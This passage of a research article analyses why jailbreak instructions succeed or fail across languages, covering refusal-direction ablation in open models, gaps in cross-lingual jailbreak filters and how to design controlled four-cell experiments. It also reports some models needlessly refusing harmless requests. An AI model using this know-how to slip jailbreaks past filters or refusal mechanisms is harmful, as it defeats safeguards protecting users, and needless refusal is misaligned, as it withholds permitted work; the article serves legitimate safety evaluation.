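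A rise therefore suggests training coverage or filtering, and a fall suggests one of the other three mechanisms, but the four cells alone can't show which mechanism is responsible. Two mechanisms can also cancel each other out.

### Comprehension

Deng and colleagues favoured this explanation for the 22-point fall they saw on ChatGPT in 2023, and the fall was indeed steepest in low-resource languages. The idea can be made precise enough to predict the cell they left out. Suppose the model takes in a translated instruction in a share $c$ of cases and otherwise answers as if the instruction weren't there. With $p_{0E}$ and $p_{0X}$ as the ASRs of plain requests,

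$$p_{XE} = c\,p_{EE} + (1-c)\,p_{0E}, \qquad p_{XX} = c\,p_{EX} + (1-c)\,p_{0X}$$

ChatGPT's ASR was 80.92% for EX, 58.66% for XX and 10.19% for plain requests in the nine languages, so the second equation gives $c = (58.66 - 10.19)/(80.92 - 10.19) \approx 0.69$. In English, ASR was 72.06% for EE and 0.63% for plain requests. With these values and $c$, the first equation predicts an ASR of about 49.6% for a translated instruction with an English request.

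A measured value near 50% would support comprehension as an explanation, and 70% would be strong evidence against it as the only one, because a model that can't understand a Swahili instruction should fail to understand it whatever language the request is in. This estimate is crude because it averages over nine languages and ignores instructions that are partly understood. It also assumes that an instruction the model doesn't understand won't reduce harmful answers, but the logic attack tested by Atil and colleagues sometimes made small models give fewer harmful answers than they gave to plain requests.

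Comprehension can't explain why translating an instruction sometimes strengthens it. In one part of Moon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 received an English system prompt and a user instruction that conflicted with it. GPT-5 followed the user's instruction more often when it was in each of five other languages than when it was in English. But averaged over all settings and all languages of the higher-ranked instruction, only Hindi and Chinese instructions had an advantage over English ones, and it was under half a point.

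### Where refusals fail

Training coverage would matter most if models learned to refuse separately in each language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that they don't, at least among open models from 2024. Researchers can read and alter an open model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Earlier work on English had found that one pattern in these numbers, the *refusal direction*, largely determines whether a model refuses.

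To find the direction in other languages, Wang and colleagues machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. For each language they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{harmful}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at every layer, at the positions just after the user's message, and kept the version whose removal reduced refusals most. Removing it means subtracting from each activation $\mathbf{x}$ the part that lies along the direction:

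$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. They then gave the altered models 572 harmful requests per language, translated the answers back into English, and used a classifier to count how many complied.

Removing the English direction made the models comply far more often in every language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had a similar effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages tested. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance to 0% in most languages.

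The exception was Yoruba, in which the unaltered Gemma already complied with about 57% of harmful requests. Adding the English direction reduced this only to 28%.

If the means of refusing is shared across languages, the failures must arise somewhere else. Wang and colleagues think they arise a step earlier, because the models don't separate harmful from harmless requests clearly enough outside English. They measured this separation with the *silhouette score*. A request at an average distance $a$ from others of its own kind and $b$ from those of the other kind has a score of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that the unaltered model complied with, followed by the average silhouette score.

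| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% / 0.306 | 1.4% / 0.288 | 3.1% / 0.283 | 4.5% / 0.276 | 56.6% / 0.230 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% / 0.496 | 3.5% / 0.218 | 11.9% / 0.227 | 10.0% / 0.241 | 82.9% / 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% / 0.389 | 13.5% / 0.241 | 14.9% / 0.196 | 21.0% / 0.214 | 74.0% / 0.288 |

On Gemma, the lower the separation in a language, the more the model complied, without exception. This pattern doesn't hold on Llama and Qwen, which both separated Yoruba requests better than German ones by this measure, yet complied with most of the Yoruba requests and few of the German ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a tight group that still lies close to the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the score is weak evidence for their account.

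Another of their experiments supports it better. They computed the average difference in the model's activations between harmful requests that got through and those the model refused. Adding this difference to the activations for refused requests got 20% to 70% of them through, and subtracting it from those for successful requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. So successful requests differ from refused ones in the model's activations, and the refusal mechanism still works once that difference is removed.

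Although none of these prompts contained a jailbreak instruction, the result narrows what training coverage could mean. A model that has learned to refuse an English role-play instruction is probably able to refuse the same instruction in Zulu, but it may not identify the Zulu version as an attack.

### What multilingual safety training covers

Researchers can test that recognition by attaching jailbreak instructions to harmless requests. If a model answers a harmless question asked alone but refuses the same question inside a jailbreak instruction, it is reacting to the instruction.

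In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag published *How I Aligned Your Model*, which has figures that allow this comparison. They built MSafeTemp, a collection of safety prompts for training in 44 languages and testing in 60. They cut the harmful phrases out of an English request, translate what remains, which they call a template, and fill the gaps with harmful, harmless or locally specific content. The template is part of the request, not a jailbreak instruction. They also put samples of the finished requests inside translated jailbreak instructions.

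| Model | Harmful answers, without instruction | Harmful answers, with instruction | Harmless requests refused, without | Harmless requests refused, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 11.9% | 16.6% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 2.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 26.6% |
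| Apertus 70B | 6.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 12.2% | 31.8% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.8% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 8.7% |

The first five models refused many more harmless requests when a jailbreak instruction surrounded the request. Almost all of these prompts were in languages other than English, so this effect isn't confined to English. The three Apertus models showed little or no increase in refusals, and the jailbreak instructions worked well on them. The comparison is approximate because the prompts with instructions were a sample. It also doesn't show whether the effect is stronger in English, because the figures pool all the languages.

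The Apertus results also limit the comprehension explanation. In a closer comparison of 199 matched requests across several dozen languages, translated instructions raised Apertus 8B's ASR from 8.0% to 26.1%. Even if translation weakened these instructions, they still had a large effect on that model. They had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, whose ASR was 0.5% either way.

A model may also learn to recognise particular wordings more than a type of attack. Neuwinger and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of requests. In one set, many requests had a deceptive framing, and rewording them within the same language made all seven models fail more often, by up to 3.7 points on average. Rewording the direct requests in the other set did not consistently increase failures. Translation rewords everything, so some of what looks like an effect of language could be an effect of unfamiliar wording.

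The training experiments concern requests. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 7B's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of closely matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's ASR fell from 15.9% to 2.0%. It refused only slightly more of the matched harmless requests (5.3%, up from 4.5%), but its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Its score on a test of school mathematics also dropped, from 84.0% to 68.5%. The models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included.

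That last finding fits well with a shared refusal mechanism and suggests that developers don't need examples in every language. It doesn't show that English examples would be enough, because the training data covered many languages. The researchers also ran their closer comparison of jailbreak instructions on models that hadn't yet had this training, so it's still unclear whether better coverage of requests makes a model more resistant to translated instructions.

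Models with English-centred training are not always safest in English. When English prompts went through the same process as the others, Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 4.1% of them, compared with an average of 10.7% across 44 languages. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, with 11.9% in English and 5.6% on average.

### Filters

If a product's filter was developed mainly with English examples of jailbreak instructions, it may miss a translated one, even if the model behind it is equally safe in both languages.

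Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, measured how large this gap might be. Their filter holds a fixed set of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. A multilingual program turns each of them, and each incoming prompt, into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. The filter blocks a prompt if its closest match in the English set is close enough:

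$$s(x) = \max_{\mathbf{c} \in \mathcal{C}} f(x) \cdot \mathbf{c} \;\ge\; \tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list for the incoming prompt, $\mathcal{C}$ is the English set and $\tau$ is a threshold. The researchers translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation programs. They report the AUC, the chance that the filter scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt (guessing gives 0.5). They also report the share of attacks the filter catches when it wrongly blocks at most 1% of harmless prompts.

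| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreak templates | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Prompts from the same source as the English set | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful behaviours | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

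On standard templates, the filter works in all four languages, but it misses more of the translated attacks (12.3% to 21.5%) than of the English ones (8.1%). On the two varied sets, it is weak in every language, and its AUC is no worse on the translated prompts than on the English ones. The drop on these sets comes from the variety of the prompts and has little to do with language.

The filter reduced successful attacks on three chat models by 96.2% on the set that shares its source and by 18.6% on Aegis. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a filter that catches about a quarter of those attacks at the strict threshold. Alanova and colleagues also list a looser setting that catches 98% of English attacks in that set but wrongly blocks 80% of harmless English prompts, so the 96.2% may come from a setting that blocks too many harmless prompts for any product to use.

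Alanova and colleagues translated whole prompts. An English template around a Thai request would probably still resemble the English set, since most of its text is English. A Thai template around an English request would resemble it less. The first table therefore lists a higher predicted ASR in both cells with a translated instruction.

Filtering can't explain much of the evidence so far. The filtering explanation predicts a rise in ASR, but ChatGPT's fell. It also can't explain differences between languages in open models that researchers run on their own machines without a filter.

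### Two kinds of language boundary

Findings from two studies seem to conflict on the effect of mixing languages. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiment, an English instruction with a request in another language produced more harmful answers than either of the single-language prompts tested. In Moon and colleagues' XIH-Bench, models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction slightly more often when the two instructions were in different languages.

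In the 2023 experiment, the language boundary separates two halves of one user's attack. Both halves serve the same goal, so telling them apart doesn't help the model. In XIH-Bench, it separates contradictory instructions from different sources, which the model has to tell apart. A single prompt can contain both kinds of boundary. If the bookshop's rule is in English and the customer puts a Spanish role-play around an English question, the change of language might help the model recognise that the role-play isn't from the shop, whether or not it also changes how effective the role-play itself is.

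The two findings also measure different quantities. Moon and colleagues average both directions of mixing and subtract the average of the two single-language cases. Here are their results for English and Hindi with the system prompt ranked above the user, as rates of compliance with the system prompt:

| | User's instruction in English | User's instruction in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt in English** | 45.9% | 52.4% |
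| **System prompt in Hindi** | 41.0% | 42.1% |

The cells that mix languages average 46.7% and the others 44.0%, so mixing helps by 2.7 points. But a tester who tried only a Hindi system prompt with an English user message would have found the lowest of the four figures and concluded that mixing is harmful.

The 2023 experiment tried mixing in only one direction. For its data, the matching calculation is

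$$B = \frac{p_{EX} + p_{XE}}{2} - \frac{p_{EE} + p_{XX}}{2} = -\frac{I}{2}$$

where $I$ is the interaction. With $q$ for the missing cell, this comes to $(q - 49.80)/2$ for ChatGPT. If $q$ is below 49.8%, mixing languages made the attack weaker on balance, and there is no disagreement to explain. The comprehension model's prediction of 49.6% would put $B$ almost exactly at zero. The high figure for EX would then come from a request in a language where ChatGPT was less careful and an instruction in the language it knew best, and the boundary itself would contribute nothing.

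The closest complete data are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues translated two parts of the same request separately, and $B$ was 0.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.75 points for Mistral Small 4.

How the boundary helps in XIH-Bench is uncertain. Moon and colleagues suggest that models process instructions more separately internally when they are in different languages. They cite earlier work in which labelling each piece of text with its source made a model better at ranking instructions. Relative to the starting rate, the benefit was largest in the Mistral models, at about 16%, and under 1% in the GPT models. This pattern would be expected if weaker models rely more on the boundary.

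The results don't fit a simple version of this idea, in which the most different languages are the easiest to keep apart. The benefit was greatest for English with Hindi (4.0 points) but smallest for English with Chinese and Hindi with Chinese (2.2 points each), although all three languages use different scripts. Pairs drawn from German, Spanish, French and Chinese fell between 2.6 and 3.6 points.

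### The language of the answer

Deng and colleagues don't report which languages ChatGPT answered in, but they mention that Llama 2 understood questions in other languages and still mostly replied in English. If the long English template kept ChatGPT's answers in English and the translated template moved them into Swahili or Javanese, the fall in ASR could have happened even if ChatGPT understood every word of the translated template. It might have been more likely to refuse in those languages, or less able to write anything useful in them.

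The direct evidence is thin, because the test in *IndicSafeEval* changed the response language by adding an English sentence to the prompt.

The instruction's language may matter partly because refusals begin with different words in different languages. To measure refusals, Wang and colleagues had to collect the typical opening words of a refusal separately for each language. Some jailbreak instructions forbid the model to use its usual refusal phrases. If such an instruction lists only English phrases and the model answers in Korean, the ban may not cover the words it would use to refuse. The instruction would then be weaker when the model answers in a language other than English. No experiment described here has tested this.

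### Telling the explanations apart

Training coverage and filtering predict a rise rather than the fall seen in ChatGPT in 2023, so at most they made the fall smaller. Source separation can't explain the fall either, because it needs a written rule for the instruction to contradict, and the prompts contained only the instruction and the request. Even in XIH-Bench, which has such a rule, the benefit between system prompt and user was under 2 points. The remaining possible explanations are comprehension, response language and faults in the machine translation. GPT-5's results under an English system prompt in XIH-Bench fit training coverage better, if OpenAI used mostly English examples to train it to rank instructions. The main mechanism may have changed as models improved, and this may have changed the direction of the effect.

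Each pair of explanations makes at least one prediction on which they differ:

| Pair | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Comprehension and training coverage | Put the instruction around harmless requests. If the model ignores a translated persona, comprehension is at fault. If it refuses with the English version and plays along with the translated one, training coverage is. |
| Comprehension and filtering | Run the same model without the filter. Only an effect of comprehension remains. |
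| Comprehension and source separation | Translate the system prompt into X too. A poorly understood instruction stays weak, while one that stood out by its language regains force. |
| Comprehension and response language | Hold the response language fixed. Only an effect of comprehension remains. |
| Training coverage and filtering | Run the same model without the filter. Only an effect of training coverage remains. |
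| Training coverage and source separation | Remove the system prompt. Training coverage still predicts a stronger translated instruction, and source separation predicts no change. |
| Training coverage and response language | Hold the response language fixed. Only an effect of training coverage remains. |
| Filtering and source separation | Check whether the prompt reached the model. A filter acts before the model has any sources to compare. |
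| Filtering and response language | Check whether the model wrote anything. A blocked prompt has no response language. |
| Source separation and response language | Change the language of the system prompt while holding the response language fixed. Only source separation predicts a change in ASR. |

Checks that involve switching off a filter require an open model or a developer willing to run them. In a closed product, an outsider can sometimes recognise a filter by its fixed message or unusually quick reply, but a model trained to give a stock refusal can look much the same.

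With an open model, a tester can also measure how strongly each prompt activates the refusal direction, $\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, in all four cells and for plain requests. If the English instruction lowers this value from its plain-request level and the translated one leaves it unchanged, the translated instruction isn't affecting the model. If the English instruction raises the value and the translated one doesn't, the model recognises the attack only in English.

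## How should the prompts and conditions be set up?

To isolate the effect of instruction language, a tester needs a jailbreak template and a set of harmful requests, each in English and in one other language, X. With 200 requests, the experiment takes five steps:

1. Save one final text of each part: the template in English and in X, and every request in English and in X.
2. Join the parts to make four prompts per request: EE, EX, XE and XX, with the instruction's language first.
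3. Add each request without an instruction, once in English and once in X.
4. Give all six versions the same system prompt, and ask for the same response language in each.
5. Send the 1,200 prompts to the model in random order.

Assembling each prompt from saved parts keeps a request in X identical in every prompt that contains it. If the tester translated each prompt as a whole, the wording of the request could change along with the language of the instruction. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by translating each part separately and having a program insert it into a fixed English sentence. Every request appears in all six versions, so an unusually easy or difficult request shifts all six rates without creating a difference between them.

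### Three effects from six rates

All the attack success rates (ASRs) in this table are invented:

| | No instruction | Instruction in English | Instruction in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request in English** | 4% | 40% (EE) | 28% (XE) |
| **Request in X** | 10% | 52% (EX) | 32% (XX) |

The effect of instruction language is the average change from translating the instruction while the request stays the same, and the effect of request language is the reverse:

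$$\Delta_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{XE} - p_{EE}) + (p_{XX} - p_{EX})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-12) + (-20)\big] = -16$$

$$\Delta_{\text{req}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{EX} - p_{EE}) + (p_{XX} - p_{XE})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[12 + 4\big] = +8$$

The interaction is the difference between the two changes inside either bracket:

$$I = (p_{XX} - p_{EX}) - (p_{XE} - p_{EE}) = -20 - (-12) = -8$$

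The attacker therefore loses 12 points by translating the instruction when the request is in English and 20 when it is in X. Testers should report both figures along with the average. If translation added 10 points for English requests and subtracted 10 for requests in X, the average would be zero and would hide both effects.

The requests without an instruction are a baseline for checking whether the translated instruction still works. Here the English instruction adds 36 points for English requests and 42 for requests in X, while the translated one adds 24 and 22, so it is weaker but still works as a jailbreak.

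### Why two languages can't reveal a "same language" effect

A tester might also want to know whether using the same language for the instruction and the request matters. With only two languages, this effect is the same as the interaction between instruction language and request language.

To prove it, let $u$ be −1 for an English instruction and +1 for one in X, and let $v$ do the same for the request. Any four rates fit the formula

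$$p = m + au + bv + c\,uv$$

because it has four unknowns for four cells. The product $uv$ is +1 when the languages match (EE and XX) and −1 when they differ (EX and XE). So the only term that can express a same-language effect is the interaction term, $c\,uv$. Adding the matching cells and subtracting the mixed ones cancels everything else:

$$(p_{EE} + p_{XX}) - (p_{EX} + p_{XE}) = 4c = I$$

In the invented table this is (40 + 32) − (52 + 28) = −8, as before. One tester could say that translating the instruction weakens the attack more when the request is in X, and another that the attack is weaker when the instruction and request are in the same language. Both descriptions fit these numbers, and testing more requests in those two languages would not show which is right.

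A third language can. It gives nine cells and three language pairs, each with its own interaction. A general same-language effect should appear in all three pairs with the same sign and about the same size, while a peculiarity of one combination should appear in only one or two. Zhou and colleagues used English, Spanish and Chinese for the two parts of their requests, so their data allow this check. The figures below, calculated from their rates of unsafe answers, are the average of the two mixed cells minus the average of the two matching ones, in percentage points:

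| Model | English and Spanish | English and Chinese | Spanish and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

The two pairs with Chinese give no evidence that mixing languages makes DeepSeek slightly less safe, but a tester who used only English and Spanish might have reported that it does. In XIH-Bench, by contrast, Moon and colleagues found that mixing helped in all 15 pairs of six languages, which is the pattern a general effect should produce.

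Leaving out language combinations can cause the same kind of ambiguity. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate or summarise 100 disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings, a legitimate task for court staff. They varied the language of the passage, the instruction and the answer. Writing the instruction in the passage's language rather than the answer's multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama 3.3 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS-20B.

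This is good evidence that instruction language can affect refusals even without a jailbreak. But in every translation task, the instruction was in the language of either the passage or the answer, because the researchers considered a third language unrealistic. Refusals may have risen because the instruction matched the passage's language or because it differed from the answer's, and only instructions in a third language could show which.

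### Controls

Translating an instruction changes more than its language. Each of these controls removes one rival explanation:

| Control | What the tester sends | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Harmless text as long as the instruction and in its language, then the harmful request | Any long text in that language changes the answer |
| Harmless instruction | A persona with harmless rules, then an ordinary question | The model can't follow long instructions in that language |
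| Paraphrase | A reworded instruction in the original language | The new wording matters, not the new language |
| Harmless requests | The jailbreak instruction, then an ordinary question | The model refuses more of everything in that language |
| Reversed order | The request first, then the instruction | The language of the last part matters |
| Delivery check | The same prompt, with a record of what arrived | Software damaged the text, or a filter stopped it |

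The neutral text could be a few paragraphs about the history of bookshops. Suppose English requests have an ASR of 4% after such a text in English and 9% after one in X. The English instruction adds 36 points beyond its control (40 − 4), and the translated one adds 19 (28 − 9). Translating the instruction therefore reduces the effect of its content by 17 points (36 − 19). The direct comparison showed a loss of only 12 points (40 − 28) because the presence of text in X raised the ASR by 5 points (9 − 4), which offset part of the loss.

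The amount of foreign text may matter in practice. In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with two translated parts against prompts with one for some requests, and prompts with equal numbers of translated parts for others. Gemini's rates of unsafe answers differed by 13.2 points in the first group and 0.0 points in the second. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of foreign text, because the two groups contained different requests. The contrast also depended on counting a prompt as unsafe if either of its two answers was unsafe. When the researchers used only the first answer, the gap was about the same size in both groups (5.7 and 7.9 points).

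For the harmless instruction, a tester could ask the model to answer as a sea captain who ends every reply with the name of his ship, and then ask an ordinary question. A program can check for the ship's name. If the model almost always follows the instruction in English but only 60% of the time in X, comprehension alone would give an ASR of about 26% for XE (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 4) and 35% for XX (0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 10). The invented table has 28% and 32%, so failure to follow the instruction would explain most of the loss.

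A tester could instead ask the model what a prompt means. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini identify both parts of each request, and it got both right in 70.4% of cases. But a model may be able to summarise an instruction without being able to follow it. Keeping only the prompts the model understood also changes the set of requests being compared, because translation affects which prompts it understands. Zhou and colleagues therefore used that restricted comparison only as a secondary check.

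Paraphrases show how much the ASR varies without a change of language. If four English versions of the same instruction range from 27% to 45%, a translation that scores 28% is within the range that rewording alone can produce. In the synonym test by Atil and colleagues, the ASR of one model changed by even more than in this example.

The test should include harmless requests because refusal rates for these can also differ between languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded 169 refusals of neutral prompts by GPT-5.2 in English and none in Swahili. With older models, the difference can go the other way. Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts in *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages. A lower ASR in Punjabi on such a model wouldn't show that it had detected an attack.

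The set of harmless requests should be large, and people should check its labels. Zhou and colleagues had only 50 harmless requests, too few to tell whether their effects were specific to harmful ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to review their prompts, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals that looked like over-refusal may therefore have been reasonable caution.

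Putting the request before the jailbreak instruction in half the prompts separates the effect of language from the effect of position. A template usually ends with the request, so an XE prompt ends in English and an EX prompt ends in X. If the model tends to reply in the language it read last, the two prompts will also differ in response language. Putting the request first reverses that difference.

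To check delivery, the tester should log the exact text sent and compare it with the saved parts. Zhou and colleagues had a program confirm that it had inserted each part exactly once and that Chinese parts contained Chinese characters. When the text passes through a PDF, a web page or another tool, the tester should log what the model received after that step. A tester who suspects a filter can send the neutral text through the same route.

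### Is the translation good enough?

Translation errors matter far more in the template than in the requests. A bad translation of one request in 200 changes a rate by at most half a percentage point, but a bad translation of the template affects every prompt that contains it. Average translation quality can therefore be excellent even when the template is badly translated.

Researchers usually check the average quality of their translations. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human reviewers proofread 100 machine-translated prompts per language and approved about 97%. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined automatic quality scores with checks by native speakers, and also translated the models' answers back into English and judged them again. These methods suit large sets of requests. For a template, a native speaker should check every sentence, and a second translator should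 translate it independently.

*Back-translation* means translating a text into language X and then back into English to compare it with the original. It can catch a missing rule or a reversed negative, but it is a poor test of style. Translation software can hide a fault by turning a stilted Swahili sentence into fluent English, or introduce a new error on the way back. The comparison may also be crude. Zhou and colleagues measured how many characters matched and obtained average scores of 0.79 for Chinese and 0.89 for Spanish, but such a score drops whenever a synonym replaces a word.

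Better translation can change results even when the questions stay the same. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) retranslated standard knowledge tests, and medium-sized models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 8B scored higher on the new versions.

Chat models can be unreliable at translating harmful material. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used a language model to translate safety and mathematics tests into 11 languages. In two of the seven collections, 978 of 6,820 translations failed and needed repair. Causes of failure in an earlier pilot included refusals, damaged formatting and missing parts of conversations. In a later check, 1.2% of the items were still in English even though they had passed the format checks.

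If translators refuse the most harmful requests and the tester drops them, the remaining set is milder than the original. Translating requests with the harmful phrases cut out, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, makes refusals less common. Conventional translation software also rarely refuses. Whatever the method, testers should report how many requests they lost and from which categories. Zhou and colleagues reported keeping 190 of 300 requests, but none of the 45 about copyright and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm.

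Even a correct translation may lose what made an instruction effective. A persona borrowed from American television may mean little in Bengali. A German translator has to decide whether the character addresses the model formally or informally, which the English leaves open. Translation also can't produce some wording. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) gives the example of Chinese evasion tactics that depend on characters, similar-sounding words or internet slang, which only people with a native command of the language can write.

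A fairer test therefore includes instructions written natively. The tester gives writers in each language the same brief, such as "a persona that has no rules, with an order not to decline", and no text to translate. Translators then translate each result into the other language:

| | Instruction used in English | Instruction used in X |
|---|---|---|
| **Written in English** | original | translation |
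| **Written in X** | translation | original |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of language, averaged over both original languages. If originals are more effective than translations in both rows, translation weakens instructions whichever language they started in. This layout also guards against regression to the mean.

Requests can have local content too, as in *TukaBench* (2026), which combines standard prompts with culturally grounded ones in African languages. A request about a local group or event isn't a translation of a standard one, so it belongs in a separate condition, outside the four cells.

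Length is harder to equalise because the same instruction usually takes more *tokens* (the words or pieces of words a model reads) in a low-resource language than in English. Cutting it to the English length would remove some of its content. It is better to keep the full instruction, report its length in tokens, and match the neutral text to that length.

### Human testers and machine translation

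*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (May 2026) makes the strongest claim for the importance of translation. It concludes that translation quality is the critical factor in whether jailbreaks work in low-resource languages, based partly on the gap between its human testers (75.82% harmful answers) and machine-translated scripts (59.84%).

| Language | Machine-translated script | Human testers | Gain | Range between testers |
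|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 | 79.49–93.75% |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 | 86.67–91.03% |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 | 29.17–78.79% |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 | 36.67–74.07% |

(The English script was the untranslated original.)

Besides translating, the testers corrected the first message, then continued the conversation themselves, adapting their approach to the model's replies. They could send up to ten messages, and they judged for themselves whether the result was harmful. The automated test replayed a fixed script regardless of the model's replies.

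The two tests also covered different models. Human testers used three models and did not try Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the study. The automated results evidently include it, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 385, which is 55 conversations on each of seven models.

The 16-point gap is itself too large. A simple average of the five human rates is 72.1%, so the published 75.82% presumably gives more weight to the languages with more conversations. Weighting the languages equally reduces the gap to 12.3 points.

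Human testers gained 15.3 points in English, where nothing needed translating, and only 11.5 on average in the four translated languages. If skill in conversation adds about as much in every language, translation explains none of the gain, except perhaps in Afrikaans. This doesn't prove that translation is unimportant, because the study used only the 55 of 537 conversations with the best back-translation scores, which left out most of the bad translations.

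The differences between testers are a more useful result for anyone designing an experiment. In isiZulu, one tester succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. Judging from the percentages, they held about 24 and 33 conversations respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Each tester did both the translating and the attacking, so we can't tell which skill mattered. But a study with only one isiZulu tester could have ranked the language as very safe or very dangerous, depending on who the tester was.

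To measure the effect of translation alone, a tester should send human and machine translations of the same prompts to the same models, and have judges score the answers without knowing which translation produced them. The tester should also use at least two human translations per language, to see how much scores vary between translations into the same language. If two Swahili versions of a template differ by 20 points, a 15-point difference between Swahili and English is weak evidence that the language matters.

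### Keeping the response language under control

When the instruction and the request are in different languages, it isn't obvious which language the model should reply in. Even when it is obvious, models sometimes reply in the wrong language, which *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls *language confusion*. The wrong language may appear in the whole answer, or only in some lines or single words.

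They tested models on ordinary prompts in 15 languages and used a language-identification program to count the answers in which every line was in the right language. The models are now old:

| Model | Prompt and answer in the same language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
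| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Every model did worse in the second column, which is closer to the mixed cells of a jailbreak experiment. Complex prompts made confusion more common, and jailbreak templates tend to be long and complex.

A higher temperature also made language confusion more common, but setting it to zero doesn't eliminate it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where a word from another language was among Qwen3-8B's likely next words. That word was the most likely one 56.74% of the time, so in those cases the model would still have switched languages at temperature zero, where it always picks the likeliest word.

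Confusion matters because the language a model answers in can affect whether it refuses. When Wuhrmann and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to translate court passages, it refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German.

A tester can let the model respond in any language and record which one it uses. This measures the total effect of instruction language, including any part that comes from a change in response language. Or the tester can request one response language in every prompt. The request must be identical in all prompts, or its own language will vary between conditions too, as it did in *IndicSafeEval*. One way to do this is to include the request in both English and X in all six conditions. To measure the effect of response language directly, the tester can run the whole set twice, once asking for answers in English and once for answers in X.

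Some answers will still be in the wrong language. Dropping them can distort the result. If a model tends to switch to English when it refuses, removing English answers from the X condition removes refusals and raises the ASR. The main analysis should keep every answer in its assigned condition and report the share of wrong-language answers in each cell.

Testers also need a rule for stray English words in answers. *TLPO* (2026), a training method against language confusion, counts them in two ways, as neutral and as errors, because an English term sometimes keeps the meaning exact. A jailbreak test probably only needs to count whole lines or sentences in English, since an English product name doesn't make an answer English.

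The language of the system prompt can also affect the results. If it is always English, any benefit of source separation is counted as part of the instruction's effect. Leaving out the system prompt avoids this, but a tester studying a product that has a system prompt should run the prompt in both languages. In a small trial by Wuhrmann and colleagues, Llama refused less often when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

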